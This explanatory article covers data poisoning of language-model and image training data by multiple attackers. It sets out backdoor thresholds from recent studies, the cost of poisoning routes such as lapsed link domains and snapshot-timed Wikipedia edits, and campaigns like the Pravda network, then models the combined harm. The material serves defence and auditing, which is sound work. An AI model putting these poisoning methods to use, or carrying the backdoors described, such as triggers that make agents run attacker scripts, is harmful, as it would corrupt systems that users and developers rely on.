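# Data poisoning by several attackers at once: estimating the harm, defending the training data and auditing the result

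## What data poisoning is, and what changes with several attackers

Data poisoning means deliberately altering a model's training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker adds examples to the data or changes existing ones, and needs no direct access to the model because the developer trains it on the altered data.

Training data is the set of examples from which a model learns its behaviour. An image classifier (a program that sorts pictures into categories) learns from labelled pictures. A language model learns mostly from web text, plus a much smaller amount of text that people write or grade for training. Few developers make all of this data themselves. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, points out that anyone who publishes a blog post may end up supplying training text.

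ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* uses the common terms "nontargeted" and "targeted" for two kinds of poisoning attack. A nontargeted attack aims only to make the model worse, for example by scattering wrong labels through the data to lower overall accuracy, and ordinary testing will usually show that something is wrong. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular behaviour and tries to keep everything else looking normal. This can be as simple as making a model praise one brand whenever the subject comes up. The targeted attack that worries defenders most is the backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular signal, called the trigger.

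### A small example

Suppose a developer trains a classifier on 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. An attacker controls 500 of them, pastes the same small patch, called the trigger, into the corner of each, and labels all 500 "truck". The model learns what cats, ships and trucks look like from the other 49,500 photographs, but it learns from the attacker's 500 that the patch means "truck", whatever else is in the picture. It therefore classifies a photograph of a cat correctly but labels the same photograph "truck" when the patch is added. The poison count is 500, and the poisoning rate is 1% of the training set.

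Two measurements describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger: if it gets 9,300 of 10,000 fresh photographs right, that is 93%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted. Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024), in *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, leave the target class out of this second test, which is sensible, since a truck that the model calls a truck proves nothing. If 1,000 of the test photographs show trucks, the tester pastes the patch onto the other 9,000, and 8,550 answers of "truck" would make an attack success rate of 95%. (Wrong labels are not essential. One of the seven attacks that Alex and colleagues tried leaves every label correct and only adds stripes to pictures of a single class, so a person checking labels by hand would find nothing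 to correct.)

Both figures can be high at once, and the reason is visible in the arithmetic of training. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, write training on poisoned data as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{D_c}[L(f_\theta(x_c), y_c)] + \mathbb{E}_{D_b}[L(f_\theta(x_b), y_b)]$$

where $D_c$ is the clean data, $D_b$ the poisoned data, $L$ the penalty for a wrong answer and $\theta$ the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Clean photographs do not carry the patch, so the model can drive down the second term at almost no cost to the first. With $m$ different triggers the second term becomes a sum of $m$ terms, one for each backdoor, and the poisoning rate becomes $\sum_k |D_b^k| / |D|$, the poisoned examples for all the triggers together over the size of the whole dataset. One rate can therefore stand for one large backdoor or for ten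 small ones.

### The stages of training a language model

A language model learns in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text, most of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example prompts with good answers, so that it responds to requests instead of continuing them. Preference training uses judgements of which of two answers is better to move the model towards the kind people prefer. Some recent recipes add practice on tasks whose results a program can check. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran all of these stages on small models. They used 100 billion tokens of web text for pretraining, about 144,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 9,369 pairs of answers for preference training and 200 practice tasks. In that pipeline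 250 poisoned items would be a tiny share of the pretraining text but nearly 3% of the preference pairs, so a poisoning rate means little until one knows the dataset. The data also comes from different people, since web authors supply the pretraining text while outside contractors often write the fine-tuning examples. Poison from one stage can strengthen or weaken the effect of an attack at another.

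### The baseline: one attacker, one backdoor

Much of the earlier work on poisoned pretraining assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, larger datasets are harder to poison because the attacker has to supply more text. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, so to control 0.1% of them, an attacker would have to write 260 million tokens and get them into a web crawl.

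Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, dropped the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They held the number of poisoned documents fixed while the models and their datasets grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

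The simple backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. To test it, Souly and colleagues gave each model 300 ordinary passages to continue, with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable each successive token is, so gibberish scores high. The text was already visibly degraded when perplexity rose by 50.

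With 100 documents, the attack failed at every model size. With 250, it worked at every size, and perplexity had risen by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents held about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest's. In Anthropic's charts, the final rise with 250 documents was near 240 for the smallest model and between 400 and 500 for the two largest. With 500 documents, it was between roughly 355 and 460 for all four models, and the sizes were hard to tell apart. "Near-constant" is therefore about right, and the small difference between sizes at 250 documents does not suggest that larger models are more resistant.

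The timing supports the same conclusion. In the runs with 500 poisoned documents, the backdoor began to appear after 20 to 25% of training, when a model had been trained on 100 to 125 of them. It never appeared in the runs with only 100 in total. The threshold for this backdoor seems to be between 100 and 250 poisoned documents.

Souly and colleagues note that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution of the poison by extra clean text. They also took a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger, at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% of the examples it saw. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples seen, whatever the rate. But the attack needed more poisoned examples when they packed many into the same batch (the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment of its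 parameters). They hypothesize that the model needs a certain number of successive adjustments on poisoned material.

The results for fine-tuning were similar. Souly and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed them. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and the German backdoor, attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. In the curves they fitted to these results, the number of poisoned examples needed for a given success rate grows roughly as $\log\log n$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 adds only about three to five poisoned examples. They advise some caution about the curves because many other formulas would fit the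 same points.

The main results come from a backdoor that only produced gibberish. Souly and colleagues chose it because they could measure it during pretraining, and it is about as easy a behaviour as a model could learn. They did not test whether it survives realistic fine-tuning and preference training. In a small simulation with the German backdoor, 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers brought attack success in the 6.9-billion-parameter model close to zero. The experiments do not show what happens well above 13 billion parameters. Each run also contained a single backdoor, so they cannot show what happens when one dataset contains several sets of poison.

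### What later experiments did to the number 250

*SilentCall* (2026) supports counting poisoned examples but undermines 250 as a general figure. It tests backdoors that make a model issue hidden calls to outside software tools, using 161 fine-tuning runs on one model of 4 billion parameters. The runs used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones. Nothing below 750 poisoned examples produced a working backdoor (90% attack success or better), even where those 750 made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. Success therefore depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. But that number was about ten times what GPT-3.5-turbo had needed to learn its German trick, and near the boundary the outcome depended on the random seed.

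Hu and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they poisoned only the pretraining data and put the model through clean versions of all the later stages. They then checked whether the finished agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer) would download and run an attacker's script when it met the trigger. They counted a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command. By that measure, all five runs with 250 poisoned documents gave 0%, and the best result with 2,500 documents was 1.4% of prompts. When poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens, about 500,000 documents, their largest model reached 92.7% for its more effective trigger, compared with 50.9% for a single attempt. The number of attempts is therefore the first thing to check when comparing attack success rates from different papers.

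The documents also differ in length. Those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the rates that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200. So 2,500 of the short documents contain about as many tokens as 250 of the long ones, yet the backdoor was still almost absent. At 50,000 documents, the same count did not produce similar results across model sizes. With the same kind of trigger, attack success was 0.6% in the smallest model, 20.8% in the middle one and 0.8% in the largest, each trained on a dataset in proportion to its size. Some of this variation must be noise, because these were single runs, and at 0.1% poison three seeds of the largest model ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% on that trigger. Even so, the results are much less regular than the curves for gibberish.

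How well a backdoor works also depends on the behaviour it is meant to trigger, in ways that nobody can yet predict. *ToxScreen* (2026) reports tests on models from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Backdoors that cause misclassification worked at or near 100% of the time in the models with 1 and 4 billion parameters, but only 2 to 15% of the time in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet that model was among the most susceptible to backdoors that switch off refusals. Backdoors that slant the sentiment of an answer worked at four model sizes but failed at two others, 7 and 70 billion parameters.

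It is safer for a defender to assume that a large clean dataset gives no protection against a simple backdoor, and that an attack may need fewer or more than 250 poisoned documents.

### Four arrangements of attackers

When there is more than one attacker, we first need to establish how their aims and plans relate. A language model that people consult about accounting software can serve as an example.

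Cooperating attackers share an aim and plan together. For example, five writers paid by one vendor agree on a single trigger phrase and divide the documents among themselves. Aligned attackers share an aim but have no joint plan, as when five resellers of the same product each post slanted material because each of them profits. Independent attackers have different aims and do not know of one another. One might be a reseller who wants praise for a product, and another a vandal who wants the model to produce gibberish after a phrase he has chosen. Competing attackers want incompatible outputs for the same input, as when two rival vendors each want to be the model's answer to "which accounting software should a small firm buy?" Two strangers who happen to choose the same trigger but want different outputs are also competing, even if neither knows it.

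Research papers mostly use a coarser distinction, between attackers who collude and attackers who don't. *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021) studies "non-colluding" attackers who poison a shared dataset, and Li and colleagues distinguish independent adversaries from collusive ones. The term "non-colluding" covers both the resellers, whose efforts may add up, and the rival vendors, whose efforts must conflict. A reader who wants to apply such a result has to check what the simulated attackers were trying to do.

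Data poisoning by many parties at once is plausible. ITPro describes Microsoft research that found 50 attempts by 31 companies, over 60 days, to plant promotional instructions in the memory of AI assistants. Those companies were manipulating assistants in use, not training data, but the same motive could easily lead companies to poison training data. Nothing suggests that the 31 companies, which came from more than a dozen industries, had a common plan.

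Sybil accounts are identities that one party runs to look like many separate contributors. A contributor is any website, account, labeller or vendor whose data enters training. Fifty accounts that post the same kind of poison may be fifty cooperating people or one person with a script. If the documents are identical, the model learns the same thing in both cases. The difference matters to the defender, because a limit on how much each account may add constrains fifty people but hardly constrains one person who can open more accounts.

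### Attackers, triggers and entry points

A report of "multiple attacks" may mean several attackers, several triggers or several entry points, and these numbers vary separately. An entry point is a place where an outsider can add data to the pipeline, such as a web crawl, a labelling job or a preference dataset.

One attacker can use many triggers. Li and colleagues put up to ten kinds of trigger into one dataset, but they avoid the term "multi-adversary attack" because a single person could have inserted them all. Many attackers can also share one trigger, as the five hired writers do. One attacker may use the same trigger through two entry points, say by editing web pages and also taking a job as a labeller.

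A large number of poisoned pages is not evidence of many attackers or many entry points. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimate that a comment planted on a web page has a 0.13% chance of reaching the training data. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who wants $n$ poisoned documents must try about $n/p$ pages, which is about 190,000 pages for 250 documents. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million, which allows for lower odds. One attacker could do all of this with one trigger and one entry point, the crawl, even though the surviving comments would sit on many unconnected websites.

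### The three quantities to estimate

For someone estimating the harm, having several attackers changes the total amount of poison, the amount behind each backdoor, and the number of separate backdoors to find. The table gives these figures for 500 poisoned documents. Where there are ten attackers, each contributes 50.

| Who poisons the data | Total poison | Poison per backdoor | Backdoors attempted |
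|---|---|---|---|
| One attacker, one trigger | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| One attacker, ten triggers | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Ten cooperating attackers, one shared trigger | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Ten aligned attackers, each with their own trigger | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Ten independent attackers, each with their own trigger | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| Ten competing attackers, one trigger, ten different outputs | 500 | 50 for each output | 10, all on the same trigger |

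Every row has the same poisoning rate, so a defender cannot tell from the rate alone which row applies. The middle column has more to do with whether an attack works. Suppose each backdoor needed 250 documents of its own, as the gibberish backdoor roughly did. With 50 documents each, the cooperating attackers would succeed and all ten independent attackers would fail. If every attacker had 250 documents, the independent group could plant ten backdoors, while the cooperating group would still plant one, perhaps a stronger one. (This treats each backdoor as if the others were absent, which is only a convenient starting assumption.) Total poison matters most when it isn't divided among different triggers. Ten resellers who simply praise the same product all push the model in one direction, as do ten vandals who only want to lower its accuracy.

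The last column determines what an audit has to do. Alex and colleagues showed with image classifiers that several backdoors can coexist in one model, so an auditor who finds one trigger and removes its effect has learned very little about how many backdoors are left.

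## Listing who can alter the training data, and where

How many backdoors an auditor should look for depends on how many parties could have planted one, so the defender first lists the entry points to the training data. For each entry point, the defender records who can add or change data, how many such parties there are, how much money or effort one of them would need to insert poisoned data, whether anyone checks their identities, and whether the data can still change after the developer has reviewed it.

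The cost of altering the data gives a rough idea of how many people would try. Without an identity check, the number of parties is a poor guide to the number of people, because many of the parties may be Sybil accounts. If the data can change after the review, the review protects only the copy that the reviewer saw. It also helps to record the maximum number of examples that any single party can supply, because this limits how many poisoned examples one attacker can add alone.

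A rough first list for a model trained on public data and hired labour might look like this. A real pipeline needs its own list.

| Entry point | Who can write to it | How many parties | Cost to an attacker | Identity check | Can the data change after review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web crawl | Anyone with a website or access to a comment box | Millions | Close to nothing per page | None | Yes, with every new crawl |
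| Editable encyclopedia | Anyone who edits an article | Very many | Time, and the risk of a ban | Weak | Yes, until the publisher takes a snapshot |
| Public dataset made of links | Whoever owns the linked domains | Up to one per domain | Tens of dollars | A payment | Yes, at every download |
| Labelling or preference work | Hired workers and the vendor's staff | Dozens to thousands | None: the attacker earns a wage | Varies by vendor | Depends on who can edit the files |
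| Benchmark | Its creators, and anyone offering training data for it | A few per benchmark | The labour of making useful data | Names on a paper | Yes, if a new version replaces the old |

### Web crawls

*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers draw on, gathers roughly 2 billion pieces of content a month. Attackers are limited because the crawler may miss a page and the developer's filters may drop it, which is why Graf and colleagues put the odds for a planted comment so low. Text can also be lost by chance. Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public-relations firms that spread state media under other names, built sites whose text appears only after a browser runs a script. Common Crawl's crawler runs no scripts, so the pages that DFRLab checked in the archive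 held no article text.

One party's text can turn up on thousands of other people's sites. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, measured this spread for Chinese state media. They searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset derived from Common Crawl, for documents that shared long passages with about 730,000 articles the authorities had scripted or chosen for distribution. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a block list of those sites would have missed most of the material.

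The shares also vary widely between languages. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which traces state media through web data, puts state media's share at up to 17.8% in Uyghur. A developer whose model must work in a small language should make a separate inventory for that language, because a few publishers may supply much of the text.

### Data that changes after the review

Most poisoning research assumes that the attacker's examples are already in the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) asked how an attacker could get them there and found two weaknesses, both involving timing.

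Some large image datasets consist only of links and captions. The publishers leave out the pictures because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, so everyone who uses the dataset has to download them from the links. By then, a link may lead to a different picture from the one the publisher saw. If the owner of a linked domain has let it lapse, anyone can buy it and serve whatever they like to the next person who downloads the dataset.

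Carlini and colleagues checked which domains had lapsed and what they cost. At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, which links to about 408 million images, that is about 40,000 images. For $1,000, the share an attacker could control ranged from at least 0.01% of some very large datasets to at least 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 set of celebrity faces. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but even COYO-700M had 0.1% of its images on cheap lapsed domains on the day it was released, because collecting it had taken nearly a year.

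To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests without serving any pictures. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They also tested the effect on a local copy of LAION-400M by replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, from domains that would have cost $1,000 to buy. A model trained on that copy misclassified a chosen picture 60% of the time. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene worked more than 90% of the time. Two attackers can't control the same link at once, because a domain has only one owner at a time, but at these prices a dozen attackers could each control a separate share of one dataset.

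The other weakness is in the snapshots of the whole encyclopedia that Wikipedia publishes on fixed dates. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit stays in the snapshot permanently if it is live when the program copies the article. The program copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when to make the edit. Carlini and colleagues made no edits themselves, but estimated from 18 months of edit records that well-timed edits would get into the snapshot for 6.5% of English articles. In 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

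They expected bans and limits on editing speed to keep a real attacker well below those figures. But such limits constrain a lone attacker more than a group. At a 6.5% success rate, getting 250 edits into a snapshot would take about 3,800 attempts. That many would be conspicuous from one account, but a hundred people would need to make only 38 each.

After the disclosure, the maintainers of six datasets published cryptographic hashes (fingerprints that reveal any change to a file), and Carlini and colleagues gave the most popular download tool an option to check them. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem with snapshots. Three datasets released after the paper's first version still had no hashes.

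The team also looked for signs that someone had already used lapsed domains in this way. In one dataset of 3.3 million images, they found a single domain where both the owner and the pictures had changed, and it was serving advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed since release, but nothing looked malicious in the few thousand domains they sampled. The prices and shares date from 2022 and 2023 and will have changed since. An inventory made today should record whether each training run reads a fixed copy of the data or fetches it again.

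### People paid to write and judge examples

Attackers usually have to spend money, but one who works as a labeller is paid to supply the data. He risks his reputation only if somebody has checked his identity. A developer's contract may name one vendor while the data comes from hundreds of workers, some of them perhaps at subcontractors. An inventory that lists only the vendor therefore omits the people who can alter the data.

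The vendor can supply most of the missing information. The developer should ask how many people worked on the job, the largest share of the data that any one of them produced, how the vendor verified their identities, and who could edit the files after the quality check. That last group includes the vendor's own staff, who may be few but can edit every example.

### Benchmarks and the data sold to improve them

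The creator of a benchmark, a standard test that developers use to compare models, can also influence training data, though few people would think of them as a contributor. Many benchmarks come with their own training examples, other parties publish datasets meant to raise scores on them, and some developers are accused of training on the test questions themselves. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who exploits this by publishing a benchmark, or a training set for one, in which a small part of the data carries a backdoor. The developer adopts the data because it raises the model's score.

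They tried this with two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B, on three tasks: answering multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, judging whether a tweet is positive or negative, and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. They poisoned 5%, 10% and 2% of the three datasets, respectively. Each row of the table covers six runs, one for each pairing of model and task.

| What the attacker controls | What the developer does | Gain on the benchmark, in points | Attack success rate |
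|---|---|---|---|
| Training data only | Trains on it and tests on an untouched benchmark | 2.3 to 37.3 | 91.7% to 100% |
| Test questions only | Trains on the test questions | 19.4 to 53.2 | 87.3% to 100% |
| Test questions only | Has a language model rewrite them, then trains on the result | 19.2 to 42.8 | 94.3% to 100% |
| Test questions only | Also removes rewrites that closely resemble the originals | 17.5 to 42.1 | 90.3% to 100% |
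| Both | Keeps training and test data separate | 14.8 to 46.8 | 82.3% to 100% |

Wu and colleagues measure the gains against a model that was never trained on the dataset in question. When the benchmark is untouched, the gains therefore presumably come from the clean examples that make up 90% or more of the data, rather than from the poison. When the attacker controls both the training and test data, he plants a shared cue in them, and the score then reflects how well the model has learned that cue.

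Rewriting the questions removed triggers made of rare words or invisible characters almost completely, but a trigger based on the subject of the question survived in more than 99% of examples because a faithful rewrite keeps the subject. Two common filters, one for improbable text and one for examples that are hard for the model to learn, caught almost none of the poisoned examples. These were more predictable than the clean ones on average, so Wu and colleagues suggest that filtering in the opposite direction may help.

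Preference data was harder to exploit. When the team put the poison into preference pairs, benchmark scores still rose, but attack success never exceeded 30%. The models had learned the poisoned preferences, but these only partly carried over to the answers they wrote for new prompts. The test covered one training method and two small models, which is too little evidence to treat preference vendors as safe.

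Each configuration ran only once, and the models are tiny by current standards. No one tested whether a developer would adopt a dataset because of such gains, when reputation and company policy also matter. The inventory should still list the provider of every benchmark whose questions, training examples or rewritten derivatives enter the training data. A developer who tunes a model for ten benchmarks may have added ten outside parties without noticing.

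### Do many parties poison training data in practice?

Many people are trying to poison training data, and some have got material into public crawls. There is much less evidence that any of them has changed a trained model, partly because most reported successes involve chatbots that search the web while they answer. A false page can reach such an answer within hours. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who posted an invented ranking of hot-dog-eating reporters and found Google's Gemini repeating it less than a day later. Although the post's title refers to training data, live search is the likely explanation, because a day is far too short for Google to have trained a new model on the page.

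**Poison Fountain** began in January 2026 with the declared aim of damaging AI systems, which its founders regard as a threat to humanity. According to Futurism, the organisers supply a stream of poisoned data, and website owners hide links to it in their pages for crawlers to find. The data is computer code with logic errors and other bugs. The claim that the members work for major American AI companies rests on one unnamed insider, who spoke to The Register. The attackers are cooperating because they follow one plan and spread the same data, though a participating website owner need never meet the others.

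No evidence has emerged that the project has changed a model, and Futurism notes that it is unclear how many sites will join or how easily AI companies can filter the material out. A few hundred documents may also be too few, because the near-constant counts that Souly and colleagues found were for backdoors. Faulty code without a trigger has to compete with all the working code in the crawl, so its share of the data probably matters more than a backdoor's does.

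**The wider protest movement.** By August 2026, a Reddit group devoted to data poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Following a group takes one click, so this is weak evidence of how many people plant poisoned data. The movement's best-known success was getting DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to say that President Trump had died of rabies. The summary relies on live search, so the episode is not evidence that the false story altered a trained model.

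The participants want different things. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes people who flood the web with misleading text and artists who alter their pictures with a tool called Nightshade to make them harder for models to learn from. Website operators have a more practical grievance. Alden (2026) explains in *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* that scrapers overload their servers, so they feed the scrapers generated nonsense to make scraping unprofitable. Most of these people are aligned attackers, who share a common enemy but have no joint plan, although some groups do coordinate particular false stories. TechRadar doubts that they will do much harm to the large commercial models, whose makers filter their data, and worries more about specialised systems in hospitals and banks, which may have narrower datasets and fewer checks.

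The **Pravda network** is a collection of pro-Russian websites that republish material from state media and sympathetic influencers in many languages. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* reports about 150 sites and more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, while the French agency VIGINUM counted over 190 sites. The sites look independent, but investigators treat them as a single coordinated operation based in Moscow, so the inventory counts them as one party with many identities, much like Sybil accounts.

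It is less certain whether the operation is aimed at AI models. The American Sunlight Project, which coined the term "LLM grooming" for the tactic, mentions only a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. DFRLab calls the intent almost certain.

The best-known figure comes from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. In March 2025 it tested ten leading chatbots on false claims from the network and reported that they repeated the claims 33% of the time. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) object in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of prompts, chose obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and grouped answers that repeated a claim with answers that flagged it as disinformation.

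In their own audit, they put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from each of two countries, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, usually while casting doubt on it. Fourteen of those 34 answers were to NewsGuard's prompts, and 20 were to prompts the team had written to match very specific Pravda stories. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the cause is mostly "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so a chatbot finds only the propaganda.

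That conclusion seems right about the chatbots they tested, but it doesn't rule out poisoning. An attacker who publishes millions of articles will probably succeed first on subjects nobody else has written about, whether or not he chose them on purpose. A NewsGuard editor, writing in Lawfare, also says false stories exploit data voids, so the two camps agree more about the mechanism than the headlines suggest. Alyukov and colleagues admit they cannot rule out a campaign aimed at such gaps, though they think a network that republishes everything is a poor fit for one. Since all four chatbots were connected to search engines, neither study shows what the underlying models had learned in training.

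DFRLab found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is at most 0.002% of a single monthly crawl. In a personal blog post, *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports 21,998 Pravda documents in the high-quality part of Nemotron, a dataset NVIDIA had already filtered, and 6,920 in the low-quality part. If the counts are right, the filter let propaganda through because it was well-formed text.

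Nobody has shown what this did to a model. DFRLab wanted to test whether a model would complete Pravda articles from their opening sentences, but the largest suitable open model, Llama 3.1 405B, had a training cutoff of December 2023, before most of the articles existed. The model did complete an article by the Russian broadcaster RT almost word for word, and Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It could not do the same for Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of its pages. Finding a page in the crawl is therefore weak evidence that its content is in a model, and some developers now remove such material from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a multilingual language model, describes filtering out the whole Pravda network.

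In the closest thing to a test of this effect, Waight and colleagues continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model that had seen little Chinese, on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers to questions in Chinese that were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Random Chinese web text and unscripted state-controlled news on the same subjects also pushed the model in that direction, but less strongly. The experiment shows that such text can shift a model, but not how far it has shifted commercial ones, because articles concentrated at the end of training have a much stronger effect than the same articles scattered through a full pretraining run.

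*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* finds that Russian and Ukrainian state media take opposing positions on Crimea, and a crawl may well contain both. Governments that publish mainly for human readers are not necessarily poisoning training data, but training a model on both positions exposes it to much the same conflicting messages as competing attackers would.

### An invented inventory

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a language model on 100,000 examples, 500 from each of 200 contributors, and then does preference training on 40,000 pairs of answers, 20,000 from each of two vendors. The developer's inventory looks like this:

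| | Fine-tuning set | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write to it | Freelance writers with accounts on the developer's website | Labellers at the two vendors, and the vendors' own staff |
| How many parties | 200 accounts | 2 vendors, unknown number of labellers |
| Most that one party can supply | 500 examples (0.5%) | 20,000 pairs (50%) |
| Cost to an attacker | None for one account; a new email address and payment account for each extra one | A labelling job, or influence over a vendor |
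| Identity check | Email address and payment account only | Each vendor makes its own and does not share the results |
| Can the data change after review? | No, the developer trains on a frozen copy | Yes, vendors may send corrected files until training begins |

If all accounts contribute equally, $k$ hostile accounts can supply at most $500k$ fine-tuning examples, or $0.5k$ per cent of the set. A backdoor that needs $N$ poisoned examples therefore takes at least $\lceil N/500 \rceil$ accounts ($N/500$ rounded up). If 250 examples are enough, one account can supply them with half its allowance. If the backdoor needs 1,000, and *SilentCall* found that success became common at about that number, two accounts must work together. Ten contributors working independently would then all fail, but if they shared a trigger they would have five times as many examples as they needed.

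The list has only two names for the preference data, but either vendor could alter half of it. If one vendor disclosed that 100 labellers had done equal shares of its work, each would account for 200 pairs, or 0.5% of the total. Without that disclosure, the developer has to treat the vendor as a single contributor with 20,000 pairs. A freelancer who writes fine-tuning examples might also work for a vendor, and the developer couldn't tell, because the vendors don't disclose their labellers' names.

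## Estimating the harm from attackers with the same aim

Training takes no account of who wrote an example. At each step, the training program works out how every example in the batch would change the model's parameters, and adds those changes together. If $k$ attackers contribute poisoned sets $D_1, \dots, D_k$, their combined effect on one step is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in D_j} \nabla_\theta L_i$$

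where $\nabla_\theta L_i$, the gradient, gives the direction in which example $i$ pushes the parameters. The sum is the same whether one person wrote all the examples or five people wrote a fifth each. When all of them link the same trigger to the same output, the gradients point in roughly the same direction and reinforce one another. Examples with different triggers mostly teach different associations, so one attacker's examples do little for another's backdoor.

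Take the fine-tuning set from the invented inventory, in which 200 accounts supply 500 examples each. Suppose five accounts are hostile, and each hides 100 poisoned examples among 400 honest ones. With a shared trigger, they have 500 examples behind a single backdoor. With five different triggers, each backdoor has only 100. The poisoning rate is 0.5% of the fine-tuning set in both cases, but the result depends on how many examples a backdoor needs:

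| Assumed threshold | One shared trigger, 500 examples | Five triggers, 100 examples each |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Works | All five work |
| 250 | Works | All five fail |
| 1,000 | Fails | All five fail |

The 250 in the middle row is only illustrative. The real threshold varies with the behaviour and the model, so a defender should run the calculation with several values. Cooperation makes the biggest difference when one attacker alone can't reach the threshold but the whole group can.

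A larger group also lets each member poison fewer examples. If each account submits 500 examples, five accounts must each poison 50 (10%) to reach a total of 250, while 50 accounts need to poison only five each (1%). An account with five odd examples looks much like a slightly careless worker's.

Aligned attackers are harder to place because they may end up with the same trigger by accident. Five resellers who praise one product will all use its name, and the name then serves as a shared trigger that nobody had to agree on. If they write about different products from the same manufacturer, one reseller's examples may help another's only a little. One rough way to allow for this is to count an attacker's own examples in full and everyone else's at a discount:

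$$n_{\text{effective}} = n_{\text{own}} + s \cdot n_{\text{others}}$$

Here $s$ is 0 if the other attackers' examples don't help an attacker at all and 1 if they help as much as his own. With 100 examples of his own and 400 from the others, an attacker reaches 250 once $s$ is at least 0.375. A single constant is a crude description of how a neural network generalises, and the defender has to measure $s$ in experiments on the model in question. Without such experiments, the defender can calculate the result for $s = 0$ and $s = 1$ and treat the two as a range.

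### A theorem that holds for any learning method

A threshold measured in experiments applies only to the kind of model and backdoor tested. *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2019) proves a weaker result that holds for every learning method, including those with built-in defences.

In their setting, $m$ parties supply training data and one attacker controls $k$ of them. The number $p$ limits how far he can alter what each controlled party sends. At $p = 1$ he chooses all of it, and at $p = 0.2$ he can, for instance, replace about one example in five. Let $\mu$ be the probability that honest training ends in some particular bad outcome, such as a model that misclassifies one chosen photograph. There is then an attack that raises the probability to at least

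$$\mu^{\,1 - pk/m}$$

minus an error that the attacker can make as small as he likes by spending more computing time.

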